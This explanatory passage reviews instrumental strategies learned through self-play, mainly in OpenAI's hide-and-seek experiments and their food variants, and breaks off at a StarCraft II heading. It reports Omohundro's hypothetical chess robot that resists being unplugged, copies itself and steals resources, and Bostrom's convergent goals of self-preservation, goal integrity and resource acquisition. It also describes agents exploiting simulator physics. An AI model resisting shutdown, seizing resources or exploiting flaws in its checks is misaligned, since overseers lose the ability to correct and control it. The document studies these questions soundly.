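# Instrumental strategies learned through self-play in hide-and-seek, StarCraft II and Dota 2

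## Self-play, reward and what counts as an instrumental strategy

Self-play trains game-playing software by having it compete against copies of itself. In 2019 OpenAI researchers used it to train teams of software players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers were frozen for the first part of every game while the hiders got ready. After long training, the hiders used that time to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them in place, and then built a shelter that the seekers could no longer climb into. Nobody had programmed the hiders to touch a ramp. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, explain that the hiders scored points only by staying out of sight, and could not score while the seekers were frozen.

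Self-play has also produced strong players of backgammon, Go and two commercial video games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Some of what these agents learned resembles tactics from human conflicts, such as fortifying a position or taking away a rival's tools. The resemblance has drawn attention because writers on AI safety have argued since 2008 that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, including acquiring resources and ensuring their own survival. Whether locking a ramp in hide-and-seek is related to that prediction depends partly on how the agent learned to do it, so this section first describes how the agents were trained.

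### Learning from reward

All these players learned at least partly by reinforcement learning, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a class of methods for tasks that take a sequence of decisions. The agent, here the software player, uses its policy, a trained function, to choose each action based on what it observes in its environment. The environment changes in response and sends back a new observation and a reward, the number that training pushes the policy to increase. This repeats until the end of the episode, which is one complete game, and then the environment resets.

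In hide-and-seek, each agent's observations include the position and velocity of whatever is in its view, and it can move, grab and lock. An episode has 240 time steps, and everyone's reward is zero for the first 96. At each later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite.

Training aims at the total over the episode, which Baker and colleagues write as a discounted sum:

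R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number just below one that makes later rewards count for slightly less. In hide-and-seek, γ is 0.998, so a point that arrives 96 steps from now is worth about 0.83 of a point now. In principle, an agent can therefore benefit from doing something useful while the seekers are frozen. It is harder to identify, during training, which of the agent's many actions in that time was the useful one.

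It does so with the help of a second network, the critic, which forecasts at every step how much discounted reward is still to come. If V is that forecast, the surprise at a given step is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

that is, the reward just received plus the new forecast, minus the old forecast. To judge an action, the algorithm adds up the surprises from that step onward, with weights that shrink by about 5 per cent a step. If the sum is positive the action becomes more likely in similar circumstances, and if it is negative, less likely. The algorithm also removes the incentive to shift an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one round of updating, which keeps a few lucky games from overturning the whole policy.

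When r is zero, as in the frozen part of the game, the surprise is just the change in the forecast. If hiders who happened to lock a ramp went on to stay hidden more often, the critic learns to forecast a higher total whenever a ramp is locked. Locking one then produces a positive surprise immediately, long before any reward arrives. Nearly all of the learning signal has to come from the forecast, because after 96 steps the shrinking weights leave less than 1 per cent of a reward's direct influence. One of the OpenAI experiments fits this account. The critic normally had access to the full state of the game during training, including things the agents could not see. When the researchers restricted it to what the agents saw, the seekers still learned to use ramps, but the hiders never learned to defend against them with the same amount of compute.

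So a policy can pick up habits that its reward function does not directly reward, without planning or understanding why the ramp matters. It must first perform the act by chance, since training cannot make an act more likely if it never occurs. Only a very specific set of actions with boxes and ramps raises the reward, and Baker and colleagues suggest that this loose connection between reward and behaviour is why their agents needed an enormous amount of experience.

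Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate results, such as collecting gold, to the reward for winning. This gives agents feedback sooner and usually speeds up learning, but it also makes it harder to tell whether an agent collected gold because gold helps it win or because collecting gold was itself rewarded.

### Opponents that keep changing

An agent alone in a fixed world eventually runs out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a single player who places black stones on a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after every black one, turns the exercise into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

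Self-play supplies that second player by having the agent interact with copies or past versions of itself, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define it in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. The opponent starts as a beginner too and improves as the agent does. If one side discovers a new trick, the other side's old habits stop earning reward, and the same update rule that taught those habits now favours whatever counters the trick. Once a counter has spread, the first side has a new problem. Leibo and colleagues named such a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, in which competing learners set each other ever harder problems and no one has to design the lessons. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, the company's own account of the hide-and-seek work, describes each new strategy as creating a pressure that did not exist before. For example, hiders have little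 reason to lock a ramp away until some seeker has learned to climb one.

Self-play does not guarantee that the problems get harder. In rock-paper-scissors every strategy loses to some other, so learners who keep adapting to each other cycle through the same strategies. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that chases its own tail. Forgetting has a similar effect, because an agent that trains only against its latest copy may lose the ability to beat an older one, and abandoned tactics can then return. The usual remedy is to draw opponents from a stock of past policies that is as varied as possible.

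Most of these games are zero-sum, which Zhang and colleagues define as the players' payoffs adding up to zero whatever strategies they choose. Hide-and-seek is close to zero-sum because every +1 for one team is a −1 for the other, but agents on either team also lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area.

In a zero-sum game, making the opponent worse off is as good as making oneself better off. This affects what agents learn, because keeping a resource from an opponent (resource denial) can earn as much reward as acquiring it, even if the agent has no use for the resource itself. Without an opponent, an agent has no such incentive, just as a person alone on a building site has no reason to lock up the ladders.

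### Instrumental strategies and convergent ones

An instrumental strategy is behaviour that earns no reward itself but helps to bring about what is rewarded. In hide-and-seek, hiders are rewarded for staying out of sight but not for locking ramps, so locking a ramp is instrumental. The distinction depends on the reward function, so nobody can identify an instrumental strategy just by watching the game. If the designers had given hiders half a point for each locked ramp, play might have looked exactly the same.

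Many instrumental strategies are useful for only one purpose. Practising penalties helps a striker win football matches but is useful for very little else. The instrumental convergence thesis is the stronger claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) made an early prediction that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". According to the paper, goal-seeking systems will model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems will then make their goals explicit and try to act as rational economic agents. Almost all will protect those goals from modification and whatever measures their success from corruption. They will also protect themselves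 from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot resists being unplugged, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources, all in order to play chess. A robot that has been switched off plays no more games, so any action that leads to being switched off is very poor by the robot's own standard. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, including chess, and nothing in the goal of playing chess makes the robot care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, repeated the argument about switching off and added that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

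*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) restated the idea with more qualifications. Bostrom argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make the agent's goal more likely to be realized "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values, and discusses five candidates, giving a reason for each and the conditions under which that reason weakens.

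| Intermediate goal | Why it would help | Where the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still work for its goal | Software that can duplicate itself may have little reason to guard any one copy |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent that keeps its present goals will go on serving them | Changing a goal can win the trust of others or save storage |
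| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | It costs time and effort, and reliable expert advice can replace it |
| Technological perfection | Better methods get more out of the same inputs | Obtaining and learning the technology may cost more than it brings |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project | The agent may lack cheap means of getting or using them, or rivals may have taken them already |

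Bostrom also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with most other plans.

Both arguments are informal, and formal results on power-seeking came later. Both also concern agents that work out what would serve their goals. Bostrom writes mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence and holds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise instrumental reasons. The agents in the OpenAI experiments instead learned useful intermediate steps through trial and error over millions of games. An agent trained this way might show the predicted pattern without any of the reasoning. It might also fail to show the pattern where the reasoning is sound, because it never came across the right behaviour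 by chance during training.

### Three questions to ask of every case

To help sort the cases, we can ask whether the designers rewarded the behaviour directly, whether the agent copied it from human play, and whether it would also serve other goals.

Creating a housing shortage in Monopoly is an example of an instrumental strategy. The game has only 32 houses, and once the bank has none left, nobody can build. Suppose a trained agent owns enough streets to cause a shortage. It puts four houses on each and refuses to trade them up for hotels, because that would return houses to the bank. Its rivals may have land and money and still be unable to build.

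Suppose an agent playing Monopoly hoards houses by refusing to upgrade them to hotels. If its only reward is a point for being the last player left in the game, the hoarding is instrumental. If the designers also gave it a small reward for every house it owns, to help it learn early on, the hoarding is rewarded directly and is very little evidence of an instrumental strategy. Sometimes only part of a behaviour is rewarded, and it is useful to separate that part from the rest. With an added reward for rent collected, for example, building houses is partly rewarded, but refusing hotels is not, because a hotel brings in more rent than four houses do.

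The housing shortage is also an old trick among keen players. An agent that began its training on records of human games could have learned it there, even if it was rewarded only for winning. An agent that began with random moves and played only against itself must have found the trick on its own. Because both kinds of agent can end up playing like humans, one has to know what went into an agent's training to tell whether it copied a strategy. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained without human games, rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that human experts use and, as Leibo and colleagues recount, later dropped some of them for new variations.

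If the agent instead aims to have as much cash as possible after an hour, regardless of how the others do, houses are still worth having because they bring in rent. Keeping them from rivals still holds down the rents the agent has to pay, but it is worth less than before because ruining someone no longer counts as success. If the aim is to keep all the players in the game for as long as possible, a housing shortage might well be useful again, because low rents bankrupt nobody. The situation matters as well as the goal, as Bostrom's wording requires. If the supply of houses is unlimited, trying to create a shortage is worthless under any of these aims. For a board game, one can work this out by reasoning alone. With a trained agent, the more direct test is to change the reward, retrain from scratch, and see whether the behaviour comes back.

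## Hide-and-seek: forts, locked ramps and exploits of the physics engine

The first two of these questions have fairly clear answers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Baker and colleagues based rewards only on visibility, and their agents started out moving at random, with no human games to copy. It is harder to tell from the standard game whether the same behaviour would serve other goals. That answer depends on what the agents did in versions where hiders could also earn points for food.

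### The arena and its rules

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research. Every episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move all the ramps and boxes. At least three of the boxes are elongated, which makes them useful for closing gaps. There are also walls and rooms that agents can't move, and their layout changes every episode.

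The agents are spheres with three kinds of action. They can move by applying a force to themselves along the floor or turning on the spot, grab the closest object and hold it for as long as they keep grabbing, and lock an object in place. They can only grab or lock objects that are close and in front of them. They have no action for jumping or climbing, so they need something sloped to move up to get off the floor.

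Each agent sees objects within a 135-degree cone in front of it, unless something blocks the view, and has 30 range sensors spaced evenly around its body. It also receives the time left in the preparation phase, the 96 steps in which the seekers are frozen. All agents use the same policy network, but each acts on its own observations and memory. Agents with separate networks also went through all six stages described below, but needed more games to do so.

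After the preparation phase, 144 of the 240 steps remain. In each one, the hiders earn a point if they are all out of sight and lose a point if any of them is visible, so their total from hiding ranges from −144 to 144. A good hiding place therefore has to hold the whole team. Straying outside an 18-metre square incurs a 10-point penalty.

Either team can lock an object, but only the team that locked it can unlock it. This rule greatly favours the hiders, who have 96 steps to lock objects before the seekers can move. The seekers cannot undo those locks for the rest of the game. If they could, locking a ramp would only delay them until they reached it and unlocked it.

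When hiders lock a box in their shelter wall, they protect something they use, because seekers could otherwise pull the wall apart. Hiders have no use for a ramp, since they are already on the floor and aim to stay there. Locking a ramp helps them only by keeping seekers from using it, which makes it a case of resource denial.

### Six stages of strategy

Baker and colleagues ran the training three times from different random starting points. They distinguished six stages of progress by watching games and measuring how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. The score alone would have been a poor guide to progress because it hardly changes when both sides improve at the same rate.

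In the first stage, seekers learned to chase, and hiders learned to run away and hide behind walls and objects. Running is a weak defence because it is hard for every hider to stay out of view by moving when there are up to three seekers.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned a better defence against being chased. During the preparation phase, before the seekers could move, they pushed boxes together or against existing walls and locked them to form a closed shelter around the whole team. In one illustrated game, the hiders built a fort from three boxes, and in another they used two boxes and a wall. Teammates often fetched a box each. The researchers also measured a large increase in the number of boxes that hiders moved and locked during this phase.

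When the hiders are inside a closed fort, seekers lose a point at every step, no matter how well they search the floor. They needed another 75 million episodes to learn how to get in. A seeker has to find a ramp, grab it, drag it against the fort, let go, and then go up the ramp and over the wall. None of this earns anything until the seeker can see a hider. From then on, the seekers gain a point at each step instead of losing one.

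The hiders adapted within about 10 million more episodes, by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they built their fort. They needed to do both, because a locked ramp can still be climbed. If they had locked it next to the fort, they would have given the seekers a permanent way in. The hiders probably learned this defence so much faster than the seekers had learned to use ramps because they already knew how to drag and lock boxes, and only had to do the same with ramps. (These episode counts are approximate. They add up to about 110 million, but when the researchers timed their standard set-up, it reached this fourth stage after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours of training.)

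The hiders learned to keep ramps away from the seekers, but how they did so depended on the rules. The researchers also trained agents in a simpler arena, the quadrant environment, which had a single room in one corner with one or two doors. Agents there could lock boxes but not ramps, and the hiders learned to pull the ramp into the room with them and then block the doors with boxes. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a similar arena with two hiders, one seeker and a ramp that could be locked. The hiders in that arena either brought the ramp inside or pushed it far from the room and locked it.

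Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, nothing had surprised the team by this point, and they suspected that the agents had nothing left to learn.

After about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to get into the forts again. The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena but left some boxes unlocked. A seeker would drag one of these boxes to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the floor to the fort, then drop inside with the hiders. The researchers called this box surfing. The seekers learned it about 270 million episodes after the hiders learned to lock the ramps, more than twice as long as all the earlier stages combined.

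The hiders responded by also locking the spare boxes before building their fort. Quanta Magazine puts this sixth stage at 458 million episodes. This strategy took resource denial further than locking ramps had, because the hiders now spent much of their preparation time on boxes that were not in anyone's way and that they did not need for their own walls.

This last defence only partly worked. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they learned it, and Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock every box. The researchers also think these six stages are probably all this environment can produce. In *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* (Benson, 2019), the lead researcher, Bowen Baker, says the whole run took under five days, with about 4,000 games running at once.

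### Box surfing and other exploits

Box surfing works because the simulated agents' movement action applies a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they are touching the ground. An agent on top of a box can therefore push itself sideways, and if it is also grabbing the box, the two are bound together and the box moves with it. This would not work in the real world. If you stand on a crate and pull at its sides, your feet push it back as hard as your hands pull it forward, so to move you would have to push against something else, such as the floor.

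Seekers still need the locked ramp because the boxes are too high to climb without one, according to Quanta Magazine. From the top of a box, a seeker can also see over walls as it moves, so it may start earning points before it reaches the fort. Baker told the magazine that the team had not expected this at all.

Climbing a wall with a ramp is an ordinary use of a ramp, even though it was not directly rewarded. Surfing is an exploit because it relies on simulator behaviour that the designers did not intend. The learning algorithm did not distinguish between them, because seekers got the same points whether they surfed or climbed into a fort.

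The agents found several other exploits, two of which involved ramps. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, quotes an OpenAI blog post on how hiders exploited the simulator's contact physics to get rid of ramps. If a hider pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, the ramp went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. Simulators like MuJoCo calculate the forces between solid objects in small time steps, and unusual pressure can produce movements that are impossible for real solid objects. Seekers used the same kind of inaccuracy to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to a 2019 Packt Hub news report that lists the exploits from OpenAI's post.

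Pushing a ramp out of the arena denies it to seekers more completely than locking it does. Seekers can still climb a locked ramp, which box surfing depends on, but they cannot use a ramp on the other side of the wall. In the quadrant environment, Baker and colleagues penalised agents for taking objects outside, which would have discouraged this trick. For the standard game, they describe a penalty only for agents that leave. They do not report how often either ramp exploit occurred, and they describe the exploits only in general terms, as agents taking advantage of inaccuracies in the physics, so it is hard to know whether these were regular tactics or occasional events.

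The hiders also learned to escape by running away indefinitely. Dharna and colleagues write that the first versions of the environment had no boundaries, and that hiders would grab a movable wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. With a head start of 96 steps, they always won. According to the list on Packt Hub, hiders learned to run endlessly with a box "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Both accounts could be true if hiders learned the trick in few training runs but always won once they had learned it.

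The accounts also differ a little on the remedy. Dharna and colleagues credit the walls added around the arena and suggest that the penalty was probably an extra precaution. OpenAI's post mentions only the penalty for keeping agents within a reasonable space. Either way, running away was a good strategy until the researchers changed the rules, so the seekers never had to find a counter to it.

The researchers could also have removed box surfing, for example by letting agents push themselves only when they were on the ground, but they left it in. It became the fifth of the six stages, and the defence against it became the sixth, so the last third of the progression depends on a flaw in the simulator. The first four stages are better evidence of what agents would learn in a world with more realistic physics, because they don't depend on that flaw. The sixth stage is a mixed case, because locking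 up equipment that an opponent could use is ordinary behaviour even if the opponent's way of using it is physically impossible.

### What the progression depended on

Baker and colleagues repeated the training under different conditions to find out what the six stages required. In one set of experiments, they varied the game less between episodes. Fewer stages emerged, even though less variety normally makes a task easier to learn.

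| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
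| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

The walls made the most difference. With random walls, the agents went through all six stages even with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, they reached four stages at most, and with one agent per team they reached two. In two of these settings, the hiders built no proper forts and instead ran away carrying a box as a shield, much like the hiders in the early versions of the game.

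One likely reason is that hiders who can use an existing wall or doorway need fewer boxes to close off a space, so they are more likely to discover the strategy by accident. The experiments compared random walls only with no walls, so they do not separate the effect of having walls from the effect of varying them. However, the agents also got as far as ramp defence in the quadrant environment, where the interior walls were always in the same place and only the doors moved. This suggests that having walls may matter more than varying them, at least for the first four stages.

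The size of each training batch also mattered. The algorithm collects ten-step snippets of play and averages over a batch of them before it adjusts the policy. The standard batch had 64,000 snippets. With 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more episodes to reach ramp defence, though the training took longer. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached it. Baker and colleagues write that these runs never converged, but OpenAI's post says only that they did not reach this stage in the allotted number of episodes, so they may just have been very slow. A plausible explanation is that successful uses of a ramp are rare at first, and in a small batch, chance variation in the other snippets can easily outweigh the few examples.

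The critic's full view of the game also mattered, since the hiders never learned ramp defence without it. A plausible reason is that a hider inside a fort can no longer see a ramp it locked at the far edge of the arena. A critic with the same limited view would have to remember the ramp to connect it with the safety that followed, but one that sees everything can take the ramp's position into account at every step.

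The strategies depended partly on the design of the game. Baker and colleagues found that changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own locks instead of shared team locks, could drastically increase the experience the agents needed to learn them. The team had also expected forts, Quanta Magazine reports, and had filled the arena with suitable building material. The hiders earned nothing for building, but the researchers had made building possible and very useful, so the same reward would not have produced these strategies in every environment.

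Larger teams got more done in the preparation phase. When hiders were defending against box surfing, teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents divided the work between them. The gain is modest, since two hiders who each locked as many boxes as a lone hider would have locked 100 per cent more. Some of the shortfall may be due to the supply of boxes, because an arena with only three or four leaves little for a second or third hider to do.

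The quadrant environment produced a more striking example of teamwork. While one hider was bringing the ramp into the room, the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate, and they used the boxes to close the doors. The agents cannot send each other messages, but they share a reward. They also share a policy, so any improvement in how one agent responds to its teammates is immediately available to all.

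To test whether competition was responsible for the forts, the researchers put agents in the same physical world with no opponents and rewarded them for curiosity. The main method rewarded agents more for reaching situations they had rarely been in. When only the boxes' positions counted as part of the situation, the agents moved boxes a lot, but without any apparent purpose. When the researchers also counted the boxes' rotation, speed and other details, the agents moved them much less, because there were many easier ways to reach a new situation. A second method, which rewards agents for encountering things that a network cannot yet predict, did only slightly better. Neither method produced the shelters that hiders build, which supports the view that agents learned to build them because seekers were looking for them.

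### Replications and later versions

Researchers have reproduced the first four stages outside OpenAI. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, used the same environment, network and training settings to test their own large-scale reinforcement learning system. Their agents learned to run and chase, lock boxes, use ramps and lock ramps, and reached the ramp-locking stage up to five times faster than in the original experiment. The replication is not completely independent, because Yi Wu worked on both projects. The team also tried to run the experiment on other publicly available systems, but none could handle training on that scale.

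Mei and colleagues then doubled the size of the play area without lengthening the episodes, so hiders had further to go in the same preparation time. The agents still learned to lock the ramps, but learning took almost twice as long with the same computing power. This shows that ramp locking does not depend on a small arena. Box surfing is not among the stages they report, or among the four stages in the 2023 single-room experiment. The evidence for it comes mainly from OpenAI's original runs.

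Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly. They also saw running and chasing, followed by fort building, and they used batches of only 3,072. They report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original, but this comparison is misleading because Baker and colleagues counted 25 million episodes, or 6 billion steps at 240 steps per episode. Kamal and colleagues also emphasise the design of the reward function and a curriculum that encourages agents to learn basic skills first. This guidance makes their forts weaker evidence that agents will find such strategies when the reward depends only on visibility.

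More recently, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained simulated four-legged robots to wrestle and fence, robot arms to play air hockey and humanoid robots to box, all against a pool of their own past versions. The agents learned a small set of moves that people could then control with a few buttons. The results show that competition still works well for teaching movement, but they add little on resource denial because these games have no ramps or boxes to take away from an opponent.

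*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the developer MirroS, departs most from the original. It uses a pretrained AI model instead of agents that start from nothing. One hider prepares the arena, then hands over to one seeker. Each agent sees the scene only through generated first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each agent reviews what went wrong and adds lessons to written notes that it can use in later rounds.

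By the fourth round, hiders were using panels to build shelters, and by the tenth, seekers were using a ramp to get over walls. At five games per round, shelters appeared within about 20 games and ramp use within about 50, compared with about 25 million and 100 million in the original experiment. In one game, a seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short of the wall, moved the ramp closer and tried again.

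*AgentGarten* rightly warns against reading these numbers as a direct measure of efficiency. OpenAI's agents had to discover through trial and error that a ramp is good for getting over a wall. A model trained on large amounts of web data has already learned this and mainly has to work out how to get the ramp into position. OpenAI's agents therefore could not have copied people, while the pretrained agents very likely drew on human knowledge of what ramps and barricades are for, even though nobody had shown them a game of hide-and-seek in this arena and their notes were empty when they began.

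## Hide-and-seek with food: the same game under different rewards

Baker and colleagues added food to hide-and-seek, which came close to a test of changing the reward and retraining from scratch. In two of their food games, hiders could earn extra points by eating while out of sight. In a third, the seekers ate and the hiders had to stop them. The researchers trained the agents separately for each game, so hiders that built forts in one game could not have learned to do so in another.

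Besides the rewards, the researchers changed the number of boxes and, in the third game, the timetable. A difference in behaviour between two games may therefore have several causes, but a behaviour that recurs despite these changes is easier to interpret.

### Food that only hidden hiders can eat

In the first game, five fixed pellets lie in a central area whose sides are a quarter as long as the room's. At every time step, hiders get a point for each pellet within reach, but only while every hider is out of sight. Eating can therefore earn up to five points a step, compared with one for hiding.

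Hiders therefore need to be next to the food and out of sight at the same time, so they gain little from running out to eat and returning to a fort somewhere else. The agents went through four stages of strategy in this game, and the hiders learned to build their fort around the food. Going to the food is not evidence of an instrumental strategy, because the researchers rewarded eating directly. The fort is better evidence, because hiders still got no reward for moving or locking a box.

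In the second game, food reappears in new places within a central square. Three hiders play against two seekers and have eight elongated boxes. To keep eating without leaving cover, the hiders have to enclose every place where food might appear. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after about 15 billion samples. With sides a fifth as long, this took about 45 billion. With sides a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort just for themselves.

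If a sample is one time step, 15 billion samples are roughly 60 million games of the standard length, and 45 billion are nearly 190 million. The larger square is only 20 per cent wider than the smaller, yet hiders needed three times as much experience to enclose it. One likely reason is that a fort helps the hiders only when it is complete. Seekers can look in through a gap, and the hiders then lose both the food and the points for hiding. A wider fort takes longer to close, so agents that are still learning will rarely finish one by chance.

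With the largest square, the hiders had a safe alternative to a large fort, since a small one still earned them the point for hiding. It is unclear whether eight boxes were too few for the large fort or the hiders just needed several times more training. Hiders in the first game did build around food in an area of the same relative width, but that doesn't settle the question. Five pellets that stay put may lie close together, so a fort around them can be smaller than the area they were scattered in.

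### Protecting food from the seekers

The third game reverses the roles. Fifty food pellets lie in a central square two-thirds the size of the arena. Seekers get 3 points for each pellet they eat, and the hiders, who gain nothing from the food themselves, lose 3.

Three hiders again play against two seekers, this time with seven elongated boxes. A game lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move for the first 100, both teams can move for the next 40, and only the seekers can move for the last 60. Hiders can therefore chase or block seekers for at most 40 steps, and after that any protection around the food has to hold without their help. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food.

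After about 70 billion samples, or some 350 million games if a sample is one step, the hiders had learned to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The hiders never built protection around the food in the middle of the arena, but the seekers could not get to it.

Trapping the seekers was an instrumental strategy in this game. The hiders earned nothing for pushing a seeker or closing a pen. Their score depended directly on keeping the seekers from eating, so that was not an instrumental strategy.

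In the version just described, a penalty attached to the arena's walls applied only part of the time. The researchers also tested the game without the penalty and with it applied throughout. Without it, the hiders learned to trap the seekers after about 35 billion samples, half as many as with the part-time penalty, and one hider stayed inside the trap with them. When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders needed about 140 billion samples, twice as many as with the part-time penalty. They then pushed the seekers with a box from the centre of the arena, presumably because this kept the hiders away from the walls.

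In ordinary hide-and-seek, a hider shut in with the seekers would lose its team a point at every step. In the food game, the team loses no points for this, because the score depends on who eats rather than who can see whom. The wall penalty made trapping harder to learn and changed how the hiders did it, but they learned it under all three versions of the rule, so the trap is unlikely to have been an accident of one training run.

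### Why trapping was cheaper than guarding

By a rough estimate, the trap needed an eighth as much barrier as a fort around the food. Suppose the arena's sides are one unit long and the food square's sides are two-thirds of a unit. A fort around the food needs four walls of that length, or about 2.7 units of barrier, all of it in the open. The strip between the food and the arena's edge is a sixth of a unit wide. In a corner of that strip, hiders can make a pen with sides of a sixth of a unit that contains no food. The arena already supplies two of the pen's walls, so the hiders have to build only the other two, which add up to a third of a unit.

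The real pens may have been larger or smaller than this, but the expected fort would clearly have been hard to build. In the game with moving food, hiders with eight boxes had ignored a square that takes one unit of barrier to enclose. Relative to the arena, the fort around the fifty pellets would have been more than two and a half times as long as that barrier, and the hiders had seven boxes.

A fort around the food also works only if the seekers are outside it. If the seekers start at random points, at least one will be among the pellets in about two games out of three. The hiders would have to push it out before they could close the fort, and by then they would have done much of the work of trapping it. A closed pen also keeps seekers away from any equipment the hiders have left out. Seekers outside a fort can use that equipment, which is why hiders in the standard game had to lock ramps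 and spare boxes as well as build.

The trap is probably also easier to discover by trial and error, because each part of the strategy can bring some benefit before the hiders have mastered the rest. If a hider pushes a seeker away from the food, the seeker has further to go and may eat a little less, even if nobody moves a box. A box in the seeker's path may delay it a little more. A fort around the food achieves very little with only three sides built, because the seekers can walk round to the fourth. This is an inference from the rules of the game, and the researchers did not measure it.

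In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents in a simpler game to collect apples worth one point each. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Neither agent gained or lost points from a hit. The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a rival stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or the rival stayed out longer. The food protection game favours disabling the opponent for both reasons, since hiders can't make up for a pellet that a seeker eats, and a sound trap lasts until the end of the game.

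Guarding can be the better choice when disabling a rival has only a brief effect. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents in a field of apples that grew back faster when other apples were nearby. A hit with the beam removed an agent for only 25 of a game's roughly 1,000 steps, and again earned nothing. At first, apples were plentiful and the agents learned not to fire. They later became so good at collecting that they stripped the field, and after about 1,500 games they began removing one another to get the last apples. They then started firing even when apples were less scarce.

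In a separate experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out and collected more apples than they did. It could not have kept all eleven rivals out of the game for long, since it would have had to remove one about every two steps unless it hit several at once. Defending a small area took much less effort. By contrast, the hiders in the food protection game had a large area to defend but only two opponents, who could not move for the first half of the game.

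### What came back and what did not

| Game | What earned the hiders points | What they built | What they denied the seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | Staying out of sight | A fort around themselves | Sight of the hiders, ramps and spare boxes |
| Fixed food | Staying out of sight, and eating while hidden | A fort around themselves and the food | Sight of the hiders |
| Moving food, smaller squares | Staying out of sight, and eating while hidden | A fort around every place where food could appear | Sight of the hiders |
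| Moving food, largest square | Staying out of sight, and eating while hidden | A small fort that left the food outside | Sight of the hiders |
| Food protection | Keeping the seekers from eating | A pen around the seekers | Freedom to move, and so the food |

In every game, the hiders learned to use boxes as barriers against the seekers, although they were never rewarded directly for using them. What they protected depended on the reward. They sheltered themselves only when they lost points for being seen. They enclosed food when they could eat it and the fort was small enough to manage, but not when their only incentive was to keep it from the seekers. Every reward gave the hiders a reason to obstruct the seekers, so the games cover a fairly narrow range of goals.

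The evidence for the food games is Baker and colleagues' description of their own agents. Mei and colleagues replicated the game without food, so their work supports the first row of the table but not the others.

Trapping appears only in the last row. Its absence from the six stages of the standard game is surprising, because it should have worked there too. Seekers in the standard game are frozen for 96 steps, almost as long as in the food protection game, and seekers shut in a corner behind boxes would not see any hiders outside. Perhaps the hiders there discovered forts first, helped by the existing walls and doorways. Once a fort was earning them most of the available points, even a perfect trap could have added only a little, and the clumsy attempts needed to learn one would have lost them points they were already getting.

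## StarCraft II: what AlphaStar learned and what it copied from people

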